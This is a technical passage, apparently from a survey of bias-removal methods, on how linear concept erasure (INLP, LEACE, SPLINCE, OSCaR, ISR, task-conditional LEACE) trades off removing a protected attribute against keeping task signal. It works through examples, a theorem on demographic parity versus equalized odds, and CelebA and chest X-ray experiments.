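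The groups that models favor also vary. Tan and colleagues found a bias toward Chinese and Caucasian men using résumés set in Singapore, and they add that asking for explanations may increase it. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. One model most often favored White women, and another White men. Changing the name on a top-five résumé pushed it out of the top five 46% of the time on average, but typing errors and changed line breaks sometimes had comparable effects. Removing only demographic directions would leave the model sensitive to these typing and formatting changes.

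## When the bias direction also carries legitimate signal

The technique assumes that no information needed for the task lies along the bias direction, but this assumption often fails. The measured bias direction is entangled with the task when it also carries information about the task label Y. This can happen because the model encodes the task and the protected attribute along overlapping directions. It can also happen when the model encodes them separately but their labels are correlated, which tilts the measured direction toward the task. Balancing the data can correct this tilt, but it cannot separate overlapping encodings.

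### Overlapping encodings

Let t be the unit vector along which representations change with the task label, u the unit vector along which they change with the protected attribute, and c the cosine of the angle between them. Projecting out u turns t into t − cu, which has length √(1 − c²). The task direction keeps 0.8 of its length when c is 0.6, but only about 0.44 when c is 0.9.

The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the noise. Suppose two equally common task classes lie two standard deviations apart along t, with the same amount of noise in every direction. Among people with the same protected attribute, the best linear classifier is right 84% of the time before the projection. Afterward, the best one is right 79% of the time if the cosine was 0.6 and 67% if it was 0.9.

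Removing the bias direction can discard legitimate signal even when Y and Z are statistically independent. In that case, the mean difference between the groups points exactly along u, so the developer has measured the right direction, but removing it still shortens t. LEACE doesn't help a retrained linear classifier here, because it discards the same direction as mean projection.

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) simulated task and attribute directions 75 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.26. Existing erasure methods removed part of the task signal even when the underlying features were uncorrelated. But at that angle, a single projection shortens the task direction by only 3%, so mild overlap is a small problem.

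### Correlated labels

Now suppose the encodings are perfectly separate. Each person's representation is (Y, Z), so the first number records only whether the person is qualified and the second records only their group. The groups are the same size, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 are qualified.

The average representation is (0.8, 1) in group 1 and (0.2, 0) in group 0, so the measured direction, which is the difference in means, is (0.6, 1). It is tilted 31 degrees from the attribute's own direction, (0, 1), toward the task direction because people in group 1 are more often qualified.

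Projecting out (0.6, 1) puts everyone on a single line. The table gives each person's position on that line, measured along the unit vector (0.857, −0.514).

| Person | Share of own group | Original | Position after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group 0 | 20% | (1, 0) | 0.857 |
| Qualified, group 1 | 80% | (1, 1) | 0.343 |
| Unqualified, group 0 | 80% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Unqualified, group 1 | 20% | (0, 1) | −0.514 |

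The average position is 0.2 × 0.857 = 0.171 in group 0 and 0.8 × 0.343 − 0.2 × 0.514 = 0.171 in group 1. The averages are equal, so the projection has worked as intended and the representation linearly guards the group.

Apart from a change of scale, the position is Y − 0.6Z. Being in group 1 lowers a person's position by 0.6 times as much as being qualified raises it, and 0.6 is the difference between the groups' qualification rates. Most of the harm falls on qualified members of group 1. If each group has 100 people and an employer fills 20 places with the highest scorers, all 20 places go to the qualified members of group 0 and none to the 80 qualified members of group 1.

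Noise makes the harm visible even without a quota. Suppose that the representation contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction. A classifier that accepts people whose first number exceeds 0.5 treats the groups alike, but after the projection the most accurate threshold, 0.171, does not:

| Person | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group 0 | 95% | 99% |
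| Qualified, group 1 | 95% | 72% |
| Unqualified, group 0 | 5% | 28% |
| Unqualified, group 1 | 5% | 1% |

Accuracy falls from 95% to 77%. Whether the pattern of errors is objectionable depends on what the label means. If it means "suitable for the job" and group 1's higher rate comes from past favoritism, the penalty to that group might be welcome. If it means "has the disease", the edit makes a hospital miss more cases in the group where the disease is more common.

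Anyone who knows Y can also still recover Z. Among qualified people, group 0 is at 0.857 and group 1 is at 0.343, while among unqualified people the positions are 0 and −0.514. The penalty that made the two averages equal is what separates the groups in both cases.

Removing (0, 1) instead would have left each person's first number unchanged. Nobody would be penalized, and the representation would carry no information about Z among people with the same Y. But the group averages would stay at 0.8 and 0.2, so the representation would still carry as much information about Z overall as the task label does.

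### Probes tilt further

Probe weights can mix in task features even more than mean differences do. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use task features even when the attribute's own features are enough to identify every group member correctly.

A support vector machine, the usual probe in INLP, separates the groups with the widest possible gap. In an invented example, the sign of each point's first coordinate is the task label and the sign of its second is the group. Most of group 1 sits at (1, 1) and the rest at (−1, 3). Most of group 0 sits at (−1, −1) and the rest at (1, −3).

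The second number alone separates the groups, with the closest points 1 away from the boundary. A probe that weights both numbers equally puts every point √2, or about 1.41, away, so maximizing the gap selects that probe. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, which erases the task label for most people. Projecting out (0, 1) instead would have preserved it.

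To test this on text, Kumar and colleagues started from classifiers that did not use the attribute at all. They had trained these on data in which the attribute never varied, so removing it should have changed nothing. They then ran INLP with the classifier's weights frozen, in four settings:

- Whether a sentence contains a number word, with sentence length as the attribute. This was synthetic text, and both labels were fully learnable.
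- Whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words as the attribute.
- Whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the attribute.
- Whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race as the attribute.

On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually dropped to 50%, and it dropped sooner when the labels were more strongly correlated. On the sentence pairs, every level of correlation above zero reduced the classifier to guessing. The tweet classifiers ended below 60%. The sentence-pair classifier did not collapse when the labels were uncorrelated, so the number of deleted dimensions cannot fully explain the collapse.

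Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy starts to fall can leave a classifier more dependent on the feature being removed. On synthetic text in which the task and sentence-length labels agreed 80% of the time, changing the sentence length after stopping at that point shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. The early projections had mixed task features with sentence-length features, so a classifier that had ignored sentence length began to depend on it.

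More data does not fix this. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, INLP got worse with larger samples because the probe became better at picking up task features that also predict the attribute. LEACE did better but still lost accuracy. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the task label and the attribute are not associated.

| Correlation between features in training | INLP | LEACE |
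|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| 0.4 | 66.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 55.7% | 72.4% |

Choosing a better direction would therefore avoid some of INLP's damage. LEACE's damage comes from the goal of making group averages equal, which applies whichever direction is removed.

### Finding out which problem is present

A simple decomposition separates the two sources of entanglement. Let a be the average difference between groups among people with the same task label, t the average difference between task labels within a group (no longer rescaled to length 1), and β the difference between the groups' shares of Y = 1. If a is the same for both task labels, then

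b = a + βt

In the worked example, a = (0, 1), t = (1, 0) and β = 0.6, which gives b = (0.6, 1). A developer with labels for both Y and Z can estimate a and t and measure the angle between them. If a and t are perpendicular, any tilt in b comes from the correlation. Otherwise, the encodings overlap, and balancing the data will not remove all of the tilt.

In a language model, the removed direction can carry both factual gender and stereotype. "Waitress" is female by definition, while "nurse" is female only by stereotype. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* reports an experiment with prompts about professions that each have a stereotype score and a factual gender score. The edits, made at the model's last layer, targeted only the stereotype. The table shows the factor by which a one-point rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means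 the score has no influence.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | SAL | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |

Both edits slightly overcorrected for stereotypes and also weakened the effect of factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, even LEACE cut the factual effect by more than half. The experiment does not show how much of this weakening comes from overlapping encodings and how much from the correlation between stereotype and fact.

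### Why no eraser can satisfy both goals

In the worked example, the choice was between equal averages overall and equal averages among people with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al., November 2026), a study of image representations, proves that this choice is unavoidable.

**Theorem.** Let the task label Y and the group label Z be binary, and let the share of people with Y = 1 differ between the two groups. If a representation linearly guards Z both overall and within each task label, then every linear score has the same average for Y = 1 as for Y = 0, so the representation has no linear task signal.

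**Proof.** Take any linear score. Guardedness within each task label means that its average depends only on the label, so it is g₁ for people with Y = 1 and g₀ for people with Y = 0, whatever their group. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of people with Y = 1 in group 1 and group 0. The average score in group 1 is then

π₁g₁ + (1 − π₁)g₀ = g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀)

and the average in group 0 is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀). The difference between the two is

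(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Guardedness overall requires this product to be zero. Because π₁ and π₀ differ, g₁ must equal g₀.

The decomposition b = a + βt also shows how much of the attribute remains after erasure. Overall erasure makes the edited b zero, so the edited a must equal −β times the edited t. In the worked example, the task difference after projection is 0.857, so the group difference within each task label is −0.6 × 0.857 = −0.514. A stronger task signal or a stronger association leaves more of the attribute behind. He and colleagues prove more generally that, even when a differs between task labels, the attribute must remain linearly readable within at least one of them.

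The result also holds for a nonlinear eraser that makes the whole representation independent of Z. Such an eraser must either lose the task information or leak the attribute among people with the same label. The proof is the same, except that it replaces the average score with the share of people whose score exceeds a threshold, for every possible threshold.

The theorem depends on Y having only two values. Suppose Y is 0, 1 or 2 for 40%, 20% and 40% of one group, and for 10%, 80% and 10% of the other. A score equal to Y averages 1 in both groups and carries no information about the group beyond Y itself, so both kinds of linear guardedness hold. With real base rates, the two averages would rarely be equal.

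When Y and Z are not associated, the two goals are compatible, but reaching one does not ensure the other. For example, if Y and Z are independent coin tosses and the representation records only whether they match, the representation alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work out Z exactly.

### Demographic parity against equalized odds

The theorem is a version of a known conflict between fairness criteria. Guarding Z overall equalizes average scores across groups, which corresponds to demographic parity, while guarding Z within each task label equalizes them across groups among people with the same true label, which corresponds to equalized odds.

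*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) states the original result and credits it to Barocas and colleagues. With a binary label, a score can satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal base rates (the share of each group with Y = 1) or the score is useless for predicting the label. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) gives a short proof that follows the same steps as the one above but uses the probability of each prediction instead of average scores.

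*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that when base rates differ, only equalized odds permits a perfect predictor. The earlier example of 50 and 30 qualified applicants showed the same thing. An edit that enforces overall guardedness therefore limits how well a linear classifier can perform, no matter how well the developer carries out the edit.

Projection meant to make a classifier blind to groups can also end up adjusting for group membership. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that the most useful decision rule under demographic parity generally needs the protected attribute, both to estimate probabilities and to set thresholds. In the worked example, the projection builds a similar group-specific threshold into the representation. Scoring people by Y − 0.6Z has the same effect as scoring them by Y and setting the threshold 0.6 higher for group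 1.

Equalized odds depends on reliable labels, so none of this proves that it is the right goal. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted statistical parity, and recommends checking whether base rates differ before enforcing or relying on it.

That check can show that the goals conflict, but not which one to prioritize. The right edit can differ even when the bias direction and the tilt are the same. If managers rated women unfairly, the correlation between "good employee" and gender is part of the bias. If doctors confirmed a disease by scan, a difference in prevalence between men and women is probably real and worth keeping.

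### How the cost grows with the association

In the worked example, the edit moved group 1 down by β times the distance between qualified and unqualified people. He and colleagues use this shift to derive a formula for the loss of task performance. They assume that scores are normally distributed with equal variance and that erasure leaves rankings within each group unchanged.

The distance between a qualified member of group 1 and an unqualified member of group 0 shrinks to 1 − β times its original value, while the distance between a qualified member of group 0 and an unqualified member of group 1 grows to 1 + β times its original value. If A is the AUROC within each group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROCs for these two comparisons become Φ((1 − β)Φ⁻¹(A)) and Φ((1 + β)Φ⁻¹(A)), respectively.

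The table applies the formula to A = 0.9, two equally large groups and an overall base rate of 50%.

| β | Qualified in group 1 against unqualified in group 0 | Qualified in group 0 against unqualified in group 1 | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.847 | 0.938 | 0.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.973 | 0.814 |
| 0.8 | 0.601 | 0.989 | 0.659 |

When the association is strong, the gains in the third column do little to offset the losses in the second, because comparisons with losses are far more common. At β = 0.8, they make up 81% of all comparisons, and those with gains make up 1%. A weak association causes very little loss overall.

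Holstege and colleagues found the same reversal in CelebA's celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the attribute to remove was sex. They varied how often the training photographs followed the association between hair color and sex, applied LEACE to the network's last layer and retrained the classifier. Hair color and sex were not associated in the test data. The table averages their accuracy figures over the two combinations of hair color and sex that fit the association and over the two that go against it.

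| Training images that fit the association | No edit, fits | No edit, goes against | LEACE, fits | LEACE, goes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.2% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| 70% | 93.1% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 62.1% | 61.4% | 85.6% |

Without the edit, the classifier used sex as a clue and did badly on people who went against the association. LEACE shifted the errors to people who fit the association. At 90%, the edited classifier did about as badly on them as the unedited one did on people who went against the association. Its average accuracy was also lower, at 73.5% against 78.9%. The pattern was similar for photographs of birds, where the classifier with LEACE did worst on the common pairings of bird and background.

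He and colleagues tested the relationship over a wider range of tasks, using the 85 pairs of CelebA labels described earlier. The value of β ran from 0 to 0.684, but most pairs were only weakly associated. They counted the loss in AUROC that came from comparing people in different groups:

| Pairs of labels | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 | 0.011–0.014 | 0.0006–0.0017 |
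| Most strongly associated third | 0.031–0.039 | 0.0010–0.0031 |

The ranges cover four pretrained models. For linear classifiers, comparisons between groups accounted for less than half of the total loss among the most weakly associated pairs and about four-fifths among the most strongly associated. The formula predicted the between-group loss to within about 0.003 on average using only measurements made before the edit, so a developer can estimate this loss for a linear classifier in advance. The formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks, because the constraint on linear scores does not apply to them.

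### A hospital that shares X-ray representations

In the most realistic test by He and colleagues, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays instead of the images. The authorized task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Patients with chest tubes are not a protected class, but the tube makes a good test case because it is visible in the image and strongly associated with the diagnosis.

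The data were 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of those with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77. The main model, RAD-DINO, had been pretrained on chest X-rays. As in the CelebA experiment, the researchers used separate sets of people for fitting LEACE, training the attacks and testing.

The authorized task unavoidably reveals some information about the tube. A recipient who knows only the diagnosis can guess that patients with a collapsed lung have tubes, and this guess has an AUROC of 0.5 + β/2, or 0.886.

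Conditional leakage is the information in the representation about whether a patient has a tube, beyond what the diagnosis already predicts. He et al. measure it with a conditional AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one when both have the same diagnosis.

| AUROC | No edit | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
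| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Chest tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse at the authorized task but left substantial conditional leakage. The 95% interval for the 0.771 was 0.744 to 0.797. Even a logistic regression reached 0.606 among patients with the same diagnosis.

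As the worked example predicts, the edit did the most harm to detection in treated patients, those with both a collapsed lung and a tube. Before the edit, the linear classifier separated their X-rays from X-rays with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube at an AUROC of 0.949. For patients with a collapsed lung but no tube, the AUROC was 0.886. After the edit, the two AUROCs were 0.614 and 0.808, so treated patients went from being easier to detect than untreated patients to being harder. For β = 0.77 and a within-group AUROC of 0.886, the formula predicts 0.61 for treated patients. The match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that the within-group AUROC stays at 0.886, and it fell to 0.808.

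Some of the lost performance came from a shortcut that a hospital would not want, because classifiers can recognize the tube used to treat a collapsed lung instead of the disease itself. A hospital needs a model that finds collapsed lungs before they are treated. But the drop from 0.886 to 0.808 was on images without a tube, where the shortcut cannot help, so LEACE also removed real signs of disease.

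The neural network lost little performance because the information about the disease remained in nonlinear form. So did most of the association that LEACE was supposed to hide, and the network's score for a collapsed lung still ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, almost as high as the diagnosis itself allows. A linear eraser reduces performance and protects against bias mainly in linear models.

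The edited data would have passed a routine audit. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as it always does after LEACE. A second common check compares the best attack on the representation with predicting the attribute from the diagnosis alone, and the attack scored lower (0.804 versus 0.886). Both checks pool patients across diagnoses, so they miss the leak. Testing within each diagnosis detects it, but requires labels for both the task and the attribute.

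Limited data explain only part of the leak. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same X-rays the hospital would release, logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. Two other pretrained models showed the same pattern, with linear task losses of about 0.17 and conditional AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648.

The study has only one medical pairing, and only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses in advance, but they had already explored the X-ray data. They kept most of the CelebA data sealed until the main experiment. On CelebA, LEACE left at least 91.5% of the conditional leakage in place, mostly in nonlinear form, and the conditional AUROC afterward was 0.860 to 0.900. However, the CelebA labels are not sensitive in themselves, and all the labels in the study are binary.

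### How residualization can add leakage

The table shows how well a neural network recovered tube status among patients with the same diagnosis. Residualization did worse than no edit by this measure.

| Pretrained model | No edit | Residualization | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 | 0.067 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.066 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 | 0.142 |

Residualization can make a representation reveal more about the attribute because the edit uses each patient's own attribute. Suppose that a representation contains only the task label Y, and that 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have Y = 1, as before. Among patients with the same label, it reveals nothing about the group. Residualization subtracts each group's average, so patients with Y = 1 move to 0.2 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 0, while patients with Y = 0 move to −0.8 in group 1 and −0.2 in group 0.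 Each of these four values occurs in only one group, so the edited representation identifies every patient's group.

Mean projection and LEACE cannot do this because they apply the same map to every group. With this one-number representation, they would delete Y altogether, so the result would leak nothing but would also be useless.

The finding doesn't contradict *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, where a linear probe could not detect patients' sex after residualization. That probe was tested on all patients together, while the later test used a neural network within each diagnosis. Sex and race are also probably much less strongly associated with most diagnoses than a chest tube is with a collapsed lung, so the increase could be far smaller for them. He and colleagues ran this comparison after their main experiment and did not test sex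 or race.

Age is a harder case because it is both a protected attribute and a medical risk factor. In the original residualization study, the strongest model's odds of predicting pleural effusion rose by about 52% with each additional ten years of age and were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients. Residualization set both effects to zero. The age effect probably exists at least partly because older people have the condition more often. The racial difference could come from a difference in prevalence, a bias in the model or a bias in who got diagnosed, and residualization removes it regardless of the cause.

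## Methods that try to keep the legitimate signal

Soft debiasing and adjustable-strength residualization can keep more of the task's signal by removing less of the attribute. Five newer methods instead change what the edit targets. OSCaR and its successor ISR leave gender in the embedding but separate it from a second concept, such as occupation. SPLINCE removes the attribute while preserving the representation's covariance with the task label. Task-conditional LEACE removes group differences only among people with the same label. WRING replaces the component it removes with a neutral one of the same length.

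### OSCaR: rotating one concept away from another

Projecting gender out of every word also removes it from words that are gendered by definition. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the damage with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model using GloVe vectors gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After projection, the probability fell to 16%.

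OSCaR keeps both gender and occupation in the embedding and makes their directions perpendicular:

1. Estimate a unit vector for each concept, v₁ and v₂. Dev and colleagues used the words "he" and "she" for gender and the top principal component of a list of occupation words for occupation.
2. Use the Gram-Schmidt process to subtract v₂'s component along v₁ and rescale the remainder to length 1. The result, v₂', is the target of the rotation.
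3. Split each word vector into a part in the plane of v₁ and v₂ and a part perpendicular to that plane. Leave the perpendicular part unchanged.
4. Rotate the part in the plane. A vector along v₁ stays where it is, a vector along v₂ turns all the way to v₂', and other vectors turn by an amount that depends on their angle from v₁.

If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) in this plane, the angle between them is 53.1 degrees. Gram-Schmidt gives v₂' = (0, 1), so v₂ turns by 36.9 degrees. A word vector halfway between v₁ and v₂ turns by half as much, and its angle from v₁ grows from 26.6 to 45 degrees. Beyond v₂ the rotation gradually weakens, reaching zero for vectors pointing directly away from v₁.

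As a side effect, this gradual rotation can give a word a component along v₁ that it didn't have before. For example, OSCaR turns a word at (0, 1) by 26 degrees, which gives it a component of −0.44 along v₁. If v₁ is the gender direction, a word that was neutral now leans toward one gender. The effect is smaller when the two directions start closer to perpendicular. Dev and colleagues describe the method with gender as v₁, but in their experiments they used occupation as v₁ and rotated gender.

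They measured bias with about 1.9 million sentence pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The woman bought a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. To measure how much legitimate gender information the embedding retained, they used pairs in which gender determines the answer. For example, a sentence about a lady implies the same sentence about a woman and contradicts the same sentence about a man. The table shows the share of correct answers with GloVe vectors.

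| Embedding | Stereotyped pairs judged neutral | Valid implications | Valid contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Every word projected | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| Hard debiasing | 32.7% | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| INLP | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| OSCaR | 41.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

OSCaR did better than projection in all three columns, though only slightly in the first. INLP reduced bias the most and lost the most valid information. With OSCaR, the model still gave the wrong answer for 58.6% of the stereotyped pairs.

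The researchers also edited the input vectors of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and then trained the whole model on the task. It classified 58.8% of the stereotyped pairs as neutral with OSCaR, 41.8% with projection and 32.1% without an edit. Both methods kept valid gender information at about the original level in RoBERTa, so the evidence that OSCaR preserves more of it than projection comes from the static GloVe vectors.

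### ISR: centering the words and repeating the rotation

OSCaR often fails to make the two concepts perpendicular. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023) re-estimated the concept directions from the edited words. In one test, OSCaR had raised the dot product between a gender direction and a pleasant–unpleasant direction from 0.029 to 0.128.

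The failure occurs because OSCaR rotates vectors around the origin, while the relevant words may all lie far from it on the same side. In the plane from the previous example, suppose the words for both concepts cluster around (10, 10). They all turn by about 31 degrees, so the differences between them largely turn together. The rotation also spreads the words out slightly, which widens the angle between the concept directions from 53 to about 73 degrees, still short of 90.

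Iterative subspace rectification (ISR) corrects this in four steps:

1. Represent each concept by two opposing word lists, such as male and female words, and take the difference between their average vectors as the direction.
2. Subtract the mean of the four list averages from every word vector, so that the origin lies among the relevant words.
3. Apply OSCaR's rotation and add the mean back.
4. Estimate the directions again and repeat. Two to four rounds are usually enough.

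For gender and pleasantness, ISR reduced the dot product to zero and the WEAT bias score from 0.610 to 0.026. OSCaR reduced the score only to 0.385, and projection raised it to 0.825.

The researchers computed these scores on the same words they used to fit the edits. They also built larger word lists, fitted each edit on a random half and tested it on the other half. Across eight pairs of concepts, the test scores average 1.11 without an edit, 0.37 with ISR, 0.34 with projection and 0.26 with INLP. ISR had the lowest score for only one of the eight pairs. It therefore has no clear advantage over projection in reducing WEAT bias on new words.

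ISR's advantage is that it preserves the male or female meaning of words almost completely. Aboagye and colleagues tested this by splitting the male and female word lists at random and measuring how strongly the two halves of each list were still associated. The score was 1.767 in the original embedding, 1.768 after ISR, 1.269 after projection and 0.553 after INLP.

ISR handles a third concept with a step modeled on Gram-Schmidt. It projects the third direction, v₃, onto the plane of the first two, then rotates v₃ away from that projection and toward the part of v₃ outside the plane, which Gram-Schmidt would also keep. Aboagye and colleagues tried this on gender words, pleasant and unpleasant words, and names common in the United States or Mexico. After five rounds, the WEAT score between names and pleasantness fell from 1.15 to 0.14.

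Perpendicular concepts can each have their own coordinate, so a developer could drop the gender coordinate when sorting résumés and keep it when working out what a pronoun refers to. However, dropping the coordinate is projection and has the same limits. ISR also changes only two of the 300 dimensions for a pair of concepts, so the gender clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found would probably remain.

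### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with the task label

OSCaR and ISR leave gender readable by design. A developer who needs linear guardedness but also wants to keep the information the task needs can use SPLINCE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. An earlier version of the paper called the method SPLICE.

Let b be the difference between the groups' average representations and s the difference between the average representations for Y = 1 and Y = 0. SPLINCE uses a matrix P that satisfies two conditions:

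- Pb = 0, the condition for linear guardedness.
- Ps = s, so the average difference between the task labels stays the same. For a label with two values, this preserves the covariance with the task.

Many matrices satisfy both conditions in a high-dimensional space. SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least on average.

In the two-group example, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 are qualified. Each representation is (Y, Z), and b = (0.6, 1). The average representation is (1, 0.8) for qualified people and (0, 0.2) for unqualified people, so their difference is s = (1, 0.6). SPLINCE writes each vector as a multiple of s plus a multiple of b and keeps only the s term, whose coefficient is (Y − 0.6Z)/0.64. The table compares the first entry after each edit, leaving out constants that are the same for everyone.

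| Edit | First entry | Average gap between qualified and unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y | 1 |
| Mean projection | 0.735(Y − 0.6Z) | 0.47 |
| LEACE | Y − 0.6Z | 0.64 |
| SPLINCE | 1.5625(Y − 0.6Z) | 1 |

SPLINCE restores the original gap but keeps the same information as mean projection or LEACE, because all three edits leave only Y − 0.6Z, multiplied by different numbers. Qualified members of group 1 still score below qualified members of group 0.

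A retrained classifier can cancel the multiplier by changing its weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves the earlier result that erasers removing the same directions lead to the same predictions after unregularized retraining if the training loss has a unique minimum. Each edited vector is a linear function of the other, so a linear classifier can produce the same scores from either. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.009 between linear models retrained after SPLINCE and those retrained after LEACE.

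SPLINCE can still help with regularized retraining, which penalizes the larger weights needed to use a shrunken task signal, and with frozen models, whose weights were fit to the signal at its original size.

The researchers tested SPLINCE with and without retraining. In one experiment, they varied how strongly being a professor was associated with gender in a set of biographies, edited BERT's last layer and retrained a regularized classifier. They then tested the classifier on biographies with no such association. The experiment on stereotypes and factual gender in language models, described earlier, involved no retraining. They report that SPLINCE outperformed SAL and LEACE on the biographies and on WinoBias.

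SPLINCE needs task labels as well as protected attributes to fit the edit, and it becomes unstable when the two are strongly associated. If b and s are parallel, no matrix can delete one and preserve the other. If they are nearly parallel, removing b also removes most of s, and SPLINCE has to stretch what remains to restore the length of s. The stretch is at least 1/sin of the angle between them, which is 2 at 30 degrees and almost 6 at 10 degrees. Any noise along the stretched direction grows by the same factor.

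### Task-conditional LEACE: removing differences within each label

SPLINCE retains the penalty on qualified members of group 1 because it still makes the overall group averages equal. The incompatibility theorem rules out removing that penalty without giving up either equal averages or the linear task signal. He and colleagues, who proved the theorem, gave up the equal averages. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, works as follows:

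1. Subtract the overall average and whiten the data, as in ordinary LEACE.
2. Among people with Y = 1, calculate the difference between the groups' averages. Do the same among people with Y = 0.
3. Project out both differences. They are rarely perpendicular, so this requires Gram-Schmidt or an equivalent calculation.
4. Reverse the whitening and add the average back.

Task-conditional LEACE produces one affine map that applies to everyone. Fitting the map requires both group and task labels, but applying it to a new person's representation requires neither. INLP within professions and Thong and Snoek's class-average directions are based on the same idea, but task-conditional LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any affine map that equalizes the groups within each task label.

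In the two-group example, the difference between the groups is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1) among qualified people and also (0, 1) among unqualified people, so the measured direction no longer has a component along the task direction. Removing it leaves the first entry unchanged and makes the second depend only on Y. Without noise, every qualified person becomes (1, 0.8) and every unqualified person becomes (0, 0.2).

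Qualified people now have the same score regardless of group. If each group has 100 people and an employer fills 20 places by lottery from the 100 top scorers, about 16 places go to group 1 and 4 to group 0. After ordinary LEACE, all 20 went to group 0. The drawback is that the groups' average first entries stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

He and colleagues compared the two versions of LEACE on the hospital X-rays described earlier. The table shows AUROCs for the main model. As before, treated patients have both a collapsed lung and a chest tube.

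| Measurement | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Treated patients, linear classifier | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated patients, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

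Task-conditional LEACE cut the linear classifier's loss by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042. Some of the recovered performance could come from the classifier using the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis, but detection also improved for untreated patients, who have no tube.

The better task performance did not come with more conditional leakage. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack's AUROC was 0.004 lower than after LEACE (95% interval, 0.021 lower to 0.014 higher). In two other pretrained models, however, the AUROC was about 0.02 higher, a small but measurable increase. Neither version gives much protection against an attack that uses a neural network.

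An ordinary audit, which tests how well an attacker can recover tube status from the representation alone, would wrongly rank task-conditional LEACE lower. The attacker does better after this edit because it keeps the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, but the diagnosis reveals that information about tube status anyway.

The method also estimates a separate direction for each label, so it needs enough people in every combination of label and group. Only about 100 of the X-rays used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung, but the representations have 768 dimensions. Among patients without a collapsed lung, logistic regression recovered tube status slightly better after task-conditional LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). When He and colleagues fitted the edit on the same X-rays the hospital would release, logistic regression performed at about chance within both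 diagnoses (0.502 and 0.483).

The results on CelebA were weaker. For the most strongly associated third of the label pairs, task-conditional LEACE removed about two-thirds of the linear loss from comparing people in different groups. It made almost no difference for the middle third. For the most weakly associated third, it was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

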